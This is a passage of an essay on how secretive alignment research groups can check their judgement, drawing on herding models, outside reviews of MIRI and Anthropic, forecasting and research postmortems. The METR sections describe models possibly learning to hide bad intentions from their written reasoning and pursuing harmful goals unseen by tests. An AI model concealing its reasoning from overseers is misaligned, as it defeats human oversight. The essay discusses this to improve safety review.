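About two years passed between the first results on language models and the main negative ones. That is not much faster than MIRI, whose leaders gave up on their closed programme about three years after it began. It also looks slow because linear probes were already in wide use, and a few researchers could have run the comparison in 2023. Researchers had probably overinvested by the time someone did, although nobody has counted the money or time they spent.

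Openness seems to have helped more with combining evidence. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not alone have made them change course. They changed course because other groups had found similar problems when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. A closed group with the same probing results might reasonably have carried on. Outsiders can also read what failed, dispute what it means and avoid repeating it, which they cannot do with MIRI's programme.

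Most of the critics of sparse autoencoders were people who liked the method. Nanda had supervised the work behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and his team had built some of the best-known autoencoders. Similarly, the decisive critic of ape-language research was a researcher who had hoped to succeed. Enthusiasts know which claims matter and have the tools to test them, so a field may depend on some of them being willing to publish negative results.

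### How sensible people can herd

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that rational people can herd even if they have no wish to conform. Suppose researchers must choose between methods A and B, which are equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each researcher runs a private test that favours the better method two times in three. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the test results behind them.

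The first researcher follows her own test. If the second researcher's test agrees with her choice, he chooses the same method. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both choose A, and the third researcher's test then favours B. Two choices of A are 2.5 times as likely if A is better as they are if B is better (5/9 against 2/9), while her own result is only twice as likely if B is better, so she should choose A. She would have chosen A whatever her test showed, so the fourth researcher learns nothing new from her choice. He and everyone after him therefore also choose A, which is called an information cascade.

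If the first two researchers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. When each test is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd ends up with the better method is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

according to Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. For p = 2/3 this is 5/7, so the crowd settles on the worse method about 29% of the time. One researcher working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd is scarcely better.

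| Who decides | Chance of choosing the worse method |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 33% |
| A long line of researchers who see earlier choices | 29% |
| The majority of 25 researchers who judge independently | 4% |

The researchers as a group have plenty of evidence but stop using it. After only four have chosen a method, there is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun and that later researchers' own tests no longer affect their choices. If they could see each other's test results as well as their choices, they would eventually settle on the better method. Even in an open field, this can fail to happen when people publish their successes but not their failures. In 2024 anyone could see that leading laboratories had chosen sparse autoencoders, but not how many people had tried them on some task and given up after disappointing results.

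Prestige makes cascades worse. If the first researcher's test is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second researcher always defers to her, and everyone relies on one test. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which would have reduced this effect. Overconfidence can help, because someone who overrates his own test will follow it and so reveal the result to others. A stubborn group with an unusual agenda might help its field in the same way, if outsiders can see what it tried.

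Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. In the 1992 paper's example, each test is right 75% of the time, and a crowd of 1,000 ends up with the better option 81% of the time without any public evidence. This rises to 86% if an average of one test result becomes public during the whole process, and to 98% if ten do. A few published negative results could therefore help a field far more than one would expect from so few.

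Laboratory experiments broadly support the model's predictions about groups. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), reviewing these experiments in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that groups of volunteers failed to make full use of their information. The model predicted individual behaviour less well. Some people trusted their own information more than they should have, which helped those who chose after them. Many also did not realise that late choices in a cascade add no evidence.

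The papers of 2026 suggest that sparse autoencoders stayed popular for reasons beyond a cascade, since good negative results should have ended a cascade quickly. Free tools and shared benchmarks make a method easier to use as more people adopt it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this kind of conformity becomes harder to break as the crowd grows. Funders may also have had some influence, as Hendrycks complained. And some researchers presumably still use autoencoders because they find them helpful for exploring a model, which the probing experiments did not rule out.

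### When less communication helps

In a cascade, people go wrong because they cannot see each other's evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman showed that a community can also go wrong when everyone shares all their evidence. In his example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think the new treatment is probably better, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but both researchers get slightly unlucky results, which happens 16% of the time.

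After all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all doubt the new treatment, so they stop testing it and the mistake becomes permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her estimate would have been about 56%. She would have run another test and might have discovered the truth.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, in which researchers saw either everyone's results or, when arranged in a ring, only their two neighbours' results. The rings were right more often but took much longer. This is the Zollman effect, which underlies the general argument for seclusion described earlier.

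*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the effect depends on the problem being very hard. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the new treatment's rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared.

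Larger communities gain little from isolation even when the treatments are nearly identical. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. The ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, a delay few fields would accept for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that a community has better ways to keep a theory under study than hiding good data. It can demand more evidence before dropping the theory, or include some people who keep testing unpopular options. In their 2016 preprint, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", though the published paper is more cautious. In his review, Zollman accepts that diversity matters only when problems are hard, and that preserving it through isolation can have drawbacks.

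A second family of models represents research as a search across a landscape, where height stands for the quality of an idea. Anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top of a smooth hill, but on rugged ground they can get stuck on a low peak. If everyone copies the best idea found so far, the whole group may end up there. Zollman lists a 2007 model by David Lazer and Allan Friedman as one in which a group benefits from exploring different places. In experiments of this kind, limiting what volunteers knew about each other's solutions sometimes improved the group's results.

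In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave complex problems to groups of 16 people connected in different ways. Groups in which people's contacts were also in contact with each other gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. A close-knit community of alignment researchers might likewise be very good at finding relevant facts but consider too few explanations.

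Alignment research seems closer than most fields to the conditions that produce the Zollman effect. It has few researchers, its results are noisy, and it may be hard to tell for years which of two research agendas is better. But in models of the effect, each round of work provides some evidence about which option is better, and a closed group studying future AI systems may not get such evidence. Narrower questions can be much easier to settle. The answer was clear once someone tested whether sparse autoencoders beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and keeping researchers apart would only have delayed it.

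### Agreement in a narrowing field

Herding also makes a field's evidence look stronger than it is. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as researchers converge on the same problems and methods, their findings agree more often, partly because their studies share techniques, assumptions, data and people. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a method. All five will be wrong 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all use the same weak comparison and it causes every error.

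The case against sparse autoencoders has some of the same weakness. Smith and colleagues cited three parallel negative results as reasons for changing course. People supervised by Nanda had produced one of them, and Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, had co-written a second. The three were separate experiments on different questions, so they still add evidence, but less than results from three unconnected groups would have. The later test by Korznikov and colleagues is useful partly because different people ran it.

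AI systems that propose research can also converge. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that wrote scientific proposals together. Adding agents did not reliably produce more varied ideas, and letting them all communicate freely encouraged early agreement. Ideas were more varied when agents first wrote on their own or worked in separate subgroups, and the proposals' quality ratings differed only modestly between setups.

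## Confidential review by outsiders

Other teams could test sparse autoencoders because the method was public. A group that fears leaks can't invite everyone to check its work, but it can show the work to a few outsiders who promise to keep it secret. How much this helps depends on what the outsiders review. They can check a result, such as a proof, or the evidence for a safety claim, such as a company's claim that its model won't sabotage anything. They can also judge whether the group should be working on something else. Only this last kind of review tests research taste directly, since a group can spend years proving correct theorems about the wrong problem.

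### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, before MIRI made its research private, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Most of this work was public, so the case is only a partial test of confidential review.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy preferred work by newer staff, partly because one of its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, might have contributed to older work. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, whose names it withheld. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The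 staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

The academics judged whether the results were sound, new and hard to obtain. The forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show that only the reviewers who already advised the funder had to compare the work with other approaches to safe AI, and so judge the research direction.

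Beforehand, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the reviews:

| Subject of paper | Soares's chance that academics would call it good | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| A proof system that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | The one academic reviewer was impressed |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | Neither academic was very interested |
| Predicting the results of slow computations | 8% | Both saw little of value, and one found gaps in the proof |
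| A theory of approximate answers | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares expected a lukewarm reception and was mostly right. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. Outside review of results worked well here. One academic found several problems in a proof, which he suspected were fixable, and MIRI posted clarifications.

The advisers were sceptical about the agenda. In the four reviews Open Philanthropy published, one adviser found the work about as promising as other safety proposals and the rest were less positive. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, which supports their scepticism. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with others it might fund,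 but called this judgement particularly tentative.

Soares accepted many of the criticisms of individual papers. He traced the disagreement about direction mainly to two of his beliefs: that highly capable AI would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The advisers were more doubtful about both. Nobody could settle these questions by reading the papers, but neither belief was secret. A closed group could let outsiders challenge such premises without showing them confidential results.

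MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, MIRI could learn nothing about its progress from a poor review. Yudkowsky had written that the most useful safety techniques would probably have simple cores, which a reviewer would think he could have found himself. By that standard, the academics were wrong to value difficulty. But many worthless ideas are also simple, so MIRI still needed another way to tell whether its ideas were good.

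### What the funder did next

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. It made the grant despite doubts about the research, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work and partly because it valued having an unusual approach in the field.

No academic had reviewed MIRI's fifth result, a method called logical induction for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them. The following year, a highly regarded machine learning researcher praised logical induction in a review. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because of that review.

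Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic, and its advisers were still sceptical on balance. One enthusiast among many sceptics is weak evidence that a direction is good. It is better evidence that the direction has some chance of being extremely valuable, which is how Open Philanthropy used it.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years, and expected to renew its support only if MIRI made a stronger case or produced impressive new work. By then MIRI had made much of its research private. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a $2.65 million grant and refers to earlier write-ups for the main pros and cons. A committee set the amount. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that Open Philanthropy averaged the votes of staff and trusted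 outside advisers, who read and discussed material from the organisations before voting on how to divide a budget.

The committee also set the size of a $7.7 million grant in 2020. This grant and part of the previous one came to about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for two years, according to MIRI (2020). In announcing these grants, Open Philanthropy did not say whether committee members had seen the closed research. The members may have examined it carefully, but outsiders cannot tell whether the largest grants followed a closer review than the smallest one.

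### METR's reviews of safety claims

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report arguing that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for requirements the company might later have to meet.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the terms of one confidential review. In August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report, with the planned redactions marked, and later an internal critique by another Anthropic team. METR could comment publicly on the redactions and found them justified on balance. Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, but it made no changes.

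METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify some of the company's figures.

METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, since such pressure might teach them to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Its staff had access to the facts but had not checked them closely enough until an outsider asked.

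METR's main objection was that a model might reason about harmful goals without writing the reasoning down, so Anthropic's tests could miss it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

METR continued these reviews in March 2026, when it reviewed the original and revised versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 separately so that readers could see what had changed. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

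The terms varied from one review to the next:

| Review | What METR could see | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions | Check METR's text before publication |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Most capable internal models and other private information | Remove its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
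| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact the review |
| 5 November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Redact the review, though METR could disclose this |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted under the October 2026 terms, reports that Anthropic redacted nothing. In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

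In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These reviews assessed safety claims, however. METR suggested further experiments, but its task was not to judge whether Anthropic's safety researchers had chosen the right agenda.

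### JASON and the 2026 auditors

The US government has used confidential scientific advisers for much longer. JASON, a group founded in 1960, consists mostly of university scientists, many with security clearances, who spend part of each summer studying technical questions for government agencies. The members keep their university jobs, so they can disappoint a sponsor without losing their livelihoods. JASON also chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after it refused to admit people DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the funding.

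JASON has sometimes advised on what the government should do as well as whether a technology works. In the 1960s a JASON study by four scientists concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would harm American interests. The study stayed secret for over 30 years, so the public could not ask officials whether they had read it. A group that picks its own members is protected from sponsors who want agreeable advisers, but it can also become homogeneous, and physicists dominated JASON's early membership.

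Outside scrutiny of AI companies is about to expand. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government was to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Anthropic also announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

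An audit of a company's controls might confirm that the company monitors its AI agents as promised and that the right people see the alerts, but it doesn't assess research directions. The company could pass this audit while its researchers spend three years on a monitoring method that will fail on more capable agents. Such audits may still help with safety, and auditors with enough access could later review research directions too, but only if asked.

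### Designing a review of an agenda

A closed group may choose reviewers who already like its work. If only one in five qualified people would favour an agenda, a group that asks five of them has a 67% chance of finding at least one supporter, whose approval it could then present as an independent endorsement. Conjecture's proposed outside approvers were all alignment researchers, which made sense for judging dangerous releases but would be too narrow for judging an agenda. A funder could choose half the reviewers, including someone from a rival school. The group could reject reviewers who might leak but not those who might disagree, and the funder could publish the number of rejections. One reviewer is not enough, given how often the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study disagreed, and reviewers should write down their verdicts before talking to each other.

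Sceptics chosen this way may lack context. The academics who read MIRI's papers had no time for long discussions, and Dewey still wasn't convinced after 100 hours. Paying reviewers for several weeks' work would help, as would having the group write out the case for its agenda, including which alternatives it rejected and why. Reviewers could then restate the case until the group agreed that they had understood it. Former members need less preparation, as Shlegeris showed when he talked to Kwa's team, but they may share the group's blind spots. A panel could include both former members and strangers. The group's staff also need time for the review. One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the 2016 grant was the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on its review.

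Adding reviewers also increases the risk of leaks, as Conjecture calculated for its own staff. The group can reduce the damage by first showing reviewers its premises, which may not be sensitive, and revealing technical details only when the verdict depends on them. This would have worked for much of the dispute between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, but less well for Conjecture's cognitive emulation, where readers needed to know the method.

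A reviewer who depends on the group for access has a reason to be gentle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with AI companies affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it challenged. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include not owning shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators with no financial stake can still depend on the company for access. A funder or board could pay the reviewers and set the terms before anyone sees the evidence. The group should not be able to withdraw quietly once it suspects the verdict will be bad. It could still remove dangerous details, provided that reviewers may tell readers how much is missing and whether their conclusions depend on it.

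Finally, the group's leaders may ignore the advice, and if the review is secret, nobody else will know. The reviewers could therefore also report to the board and main funders, and the leaders would have to answer in writing by a set date. A short public notice could state who took part, whether they supported the research direction and how many of their recommendations the group accepted. A year later, the same reviewers could check what the group had done about the recommendations. Leaders could still reject good advice, but the board could compare their reasons with what happened next.

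## Forecasts, kill criteria and postmortems

A group that won't show its agenda to outsiders can still check its own judgement. Before a project starts, members can write down how likely they think it is to succeed and which result would make them stop. When it ends, they can work out why they were right or wrong. This requires keeping records, even if they stay private. Leverage Research often failed to keep them, and Conjecture's secrecy policy discouraged it.

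### Scoring a group's forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and these outcomes. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Suppose a team gives each of ten research agendas an 80% chance of success, and four succeed. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the team's score is

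(4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40.

A colleague who gave every agenda a 40% chance would score 0.24. When a forecaster gives the same probability f every time and a share r of the agendas succeed, the score is the sum of two parts:

(f − r)² + r(1 − r).

For the team, these parts are 0.16 and 0.24. The 0.16 is miscalibration, which the team could have avoided by being less confident. The 0.24 comes from some agendas succeeding and others failing, and a forecaster can reduce it only by telling them apart in advance.

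Someone with research taste can do better. Suppose another colleague gives five of the agendas a 60% chance of success, and three succeed. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one succeeds. Her score is 0.20. She is no better calibrated than the colleague who said 40% throughout, so the whole improvement comes from picking out the better agendas.

Ten agendas are too few to measure either ability well. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That is just enough to show that a forecast of 80% was too high, but a team that had forecast 70% might only have been unlucky. A group that finishes one agenda every two years would need 20 years to complete ten.

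Forecasts of single experiments accumulate faster than forecasts of whole agendas. Forty successes in a hundred would narrow the estimated success rate to about 30–50%. The Canadian intelligence analysts made over 1,500 forecasts that could be scored. But experiments within one agenda tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent tests. A good record on experiments is also only indirect evidence that someone chooses agendas well.

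### How well researchers predict results

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments, some involving money and some not. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more relevant experience did no better than the rest.

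DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts, as a group, predicted the results better than students and other non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. Ranking is the part of the exercise closest to research taste. This was one experiment in behavioural economics, but it gives a closed group a reason to average everyone's private forecasts rather than defer to its most eminent member. Averaging helps less if everyone makes the same mistake, which is more likely in a homogeneous group.

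Other researchers have predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. Some did so in prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* pools four such projects. The markets were right in 76 of 104 cases (73%), and surveys of researchers were right in 68 of 103 (66%). Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of findings replicate in large replication projects, according to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) concluded from the pooled data in *Predicting replicability* that scientific communities know something about which of their findings are reliable. A closed group could run a survey almost as easily as a market, and the difference in accuracy is small enough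 to be chance.

Predicting which new AI idea will work seems harder for people. Wen and colleagues' panels of experts did no better than a coin toss. The same team also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026) trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026) asked five leading models, without special training, how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine learning system's score.

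| Task | Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two ideas, 45 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Same 45 pairs | Trained GPT-4.1 | 64.4% |
| Better of two ideas, 1,585 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | Trained GPT-4.1 | 77% |
| Unpublished idea against a standard method, 33 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | Trained GPT-4.1 | 63.6% |
| Better of two ideas, 869 pairs (Mule and colleagues) | GPT-5, not specially trained | 61.1% |
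| Same 869 pairs | Small trained model | 77.1% |
| Whether a change helps or hurts, 269 changes (Bansal and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5, not specially trained | 82% |

The unpublished ideas most resemble a closed group's situation, but 21 right out of 33 could be luck. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, and their training and test ideas came from the same years, which probably made the task easier than predicting new research. Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly favored mathematically complex ideas that did not work, and that the trained model made this mistake less often.

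Even Opus 5.5 was better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half their variation with the actual results, and it underestimated large effects, which a group hoping for one big success needs to recognise. Still, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain of the best one available. They also found no sign that the models favoured their own ideas. A secretive group could therefore use a model it runs itself as a second opinion on experiments, though there is no comparable evidence for whole agendas.

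### Stopping in time

People who have put a lot into a failing project often put in more, which is called escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played executives who divided research money between divisions of a company. They gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves earlier. Stopping would have meant admitting a mistake. Outsiders don't have this problem because they didn't make the original choice, but a closed group depends on people who either made it or joined because they agreed with it.

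Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, describe something similar at Redwood Research, the alignment nonprofit where they work. Greenblatt tried to explain how small language models choose between the words "is" and "was". The calculations came to need a lot of computing power, and the team worked hard on software to make them feasible instead of switching to something easier. Greenblatt now thinks he spent too long on this. The cause may have been inexperience rather than reluctance to admit a mistake, and he blames poor rules of thumb about when to give up.

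A kill criterion is a result or date at which researchers will stop a project. They choose it before they have anything to defend. For example, they might agree to drop a monitoring method if by 1 March it catches fewer than half of the attacks that a simple keyword filter misses. They can still change their minds in March, but they have to explain why a result they had called a failure no longer counts as one.

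When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. It needed about 1.4 times less computing time to reach a given result, but the margin of error (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The model also read more widely in this setup, so any gain may have had nothing to do with the kill criteria.

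A kill criterion saves money only if early results predict later ones. Suppose ten agendas would each take a team four years, and two of them would succeed. The group checks each agenda after one year and continues only those that pass. A useful check might pass 80% of the agendas that would succeed and 30% of the others, while a useless one would pass half of each.

| Policy | Team-years spent | Expected successes | Team-years per success |
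|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Useful check | 22 | 1.6 | 14 |
| Useless check | 25 | 1 | 25 |

Using the useless check is worse than having no check. The useful check stops one in five good agendas, but it also saves time that researchers could spend on new attempts.

Early signs can be uninformative even in a well-understood process. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 language models and several statistical methods could predict the rest of real AI training runs from the first fifth. Some continued smooth curves well, but none could reliably predict which runs would fail. If failure is hard to predict for a training run with a number logged at every step, a one-year check on an alignment agenda may well be closer to useless than useful.

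### AstraZeneca's drug pipeline

Drug companies have to choose projects years before they know the results, and they can count their failures. AstraZeneca reviewed its drug projects from 2005 to 2010 in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the company had been bringing more drugs into late development than the industry average, but those drugs failed more often.

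In 2011 AstraZeneca started judging drug projects by five questions, which it calls the 5R framework. They ask whether a project has the right target (the part of the body's chemistry that the drug acts on), tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The questions give managers the same grounds for stopping any project, whoever proposed it, although they are not kill criteria in the strict sense.

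The share of the company's candidate drugs that completed Phase III, the last large trials before approval, then rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018). This is one of the few cases where an organisation examined its failures, changed how it chose projects and then published figures for both periods.

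The figures don't show that the framework caused the rise. AstraZeneca's paper *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* says the company's productivity was below the industry average in 2005–2010. A company that starts from an unusually bad period is likely to improve whatever it does. The framework was also only part of a larger change in research strategy. Drugs usually take more than five years from selection to the end of Phase III, so AstraZeneca probably chose many of the later successes before 2011. The framework couldn't have improved the original choice of those drugs, only later decisions about which drugs to drop.

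A company can also raise its success rate by choosing easier projects. BioCentury noted that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and thought new biology would be a better test. Alignment groups work mostly on the equivalent of new biology. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) also notes that the study's leader headed the unit that had improved. The number of drugs completing trials is hard to fake, but he and his colleagues chose which years to compare.

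### Postmortems by AI safety groups

Redwood Research has written about its failures in more detail than most AI safety groups. In 2021 it tried to build a classifier that would stop a language model from ever continuing a story with an injury. It used adversarial training, in which people look for examples that fool the classifier and researchers then train it on them. Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, reported that the project had fallen well short of its goal. The classifier still failed on ordinary random text. After about 40 minutes of trying, a researcher also got it to assign only a 0.10% chance of injury to a passage in which a man's eyes explode.

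This was a good postmortem in several ways. Redwood had set a clear goal, compared the result with it, and apologised for an earlier post that had made the project sound more successful than it was. But the apology came after outsiders complained. Shlegeris recalls that many people criticised the first post and that Holden Karnofsky was the most helpful of them. Redwood had felt pressure to look competent because it was competing with Anthropic for staff. A closed group would have had the same motive to overstate its success, but fewer readers to object.

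In its 2022 postmortem, Redwood also judged its execution more harshly than the idea behind the project. It wrote that its training choices might explain the poor results, so it had not shown that the approach couldn't work, and it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes. By 2026 Shlegeris thought the project had had very little influence and the team should have started with something that took a month. A group that has just finished a project may find it easier to admit that it did the work badly than that it chose the wrong project.

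Redwood began its interpretability research in late 2021, partly because Shlegeris thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason. The team then devised a way to score how well an explanation accounted for what a model did. Explanations that researchers had already given received unimpressive scores. In December 2022 Shlegeris spent a quiet week considering whether the whole direction made sense, and he became much more pessimistic about it. He and Greenblatt now say they should probably not have done interpretability at all.

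The score worked much like a kill criterion, although nobody had agreed beforehand which number would count as failure. Any closed group could build such a measure for itself. Redwood reached its conclusion in about a year, sooner than MIRI or DeepMind changed course, but the three projects differed too much in size and ambition for this to show which group learned fastest.

All such accounts depend on imperfect memory. Shlegeris says he wishes he had "more data on exactly what we were imagining when", and a written forecast from 2021 would have provided some. Both men also know how the field developed afterwards, so they may be criticizing decisions that looked reasonable at the time.

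There are also smaller postmortems. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) lists projects that an independent researcher abandoned quickly during a sabbatical, most of them with negative results. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* reports that its organiser badly underestimated how hard it would be to write study guides, and lists what to do differently next time. People who publish postmortems are probably more honest with themselves than average, so these examples make the field look better at learning from failure than it is.

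### Practising on past results

A file of old forecasts and results can also train newcomers. Shlegeris suggests an interpretability exercise in which a researcher takes two features of a text, such as its language and its subject, and guesses which one a model represents more strongly. The researcher then runs the test, and repeats this a hundred times to see whether the guesses improve. This exercise gives an objective answer within minutes, whereas Olah's exercises depend mostly on other people's opinions.

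Language models evidently learn a lot from such records. In Wen and colleagues' main test, training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. In Zhao and colleagues' study, showing a model how related training runs had turned out reduced its error on one kind of curve by 39%. People may learn more slowly, but a closed group has the advantage that its records can include the failures that published papers leave out.

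What the trainee learns depends on who decides the right answers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge papers by signals such as citations, which teaches it what the scientific community values. A group that uses its leaders' ratings instead would teach newcomers its leaders' taste, including their mistakes.

### Vague goals, gaming and slow results

Forecasts are useless if nobody can tell whether they came true, as with Soares's "reasonably soon". Early research often has no obvious measure of success, and AI models also perform worse without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, their efficiency fell by roughly half, though with only four tasks this could be chance. A group can at least name someone outside the project to judge whether it succeeded, and have that person state their criteria beforehand.

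People can game precise goals. A team that wants to continue can choose a threshold it is sure to pass, and a forecaster who wants a good Brier score can stick to easy questions. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions, and basing pay or promotion on them is risky. A team can also fool itself with a measure it isn't trying to game. Redwood suspected that much of its classifier's apparent improvement came from recognising telltale signs of its contractors' examples, without the classifier becoming more reliable on other examples.

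Groups also score forecasts only for the projects they carry out, so a group that rejects the best proposals may still have perfectly calibrated forecasts. To check for this, it could run a few rejected proposals chosen at random, much as Kanke ran AI models' lower-ranked ideas. AI agents are making this practical for small experiments. Anthropic reports that agents working on a set of known alignment failures found a method that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

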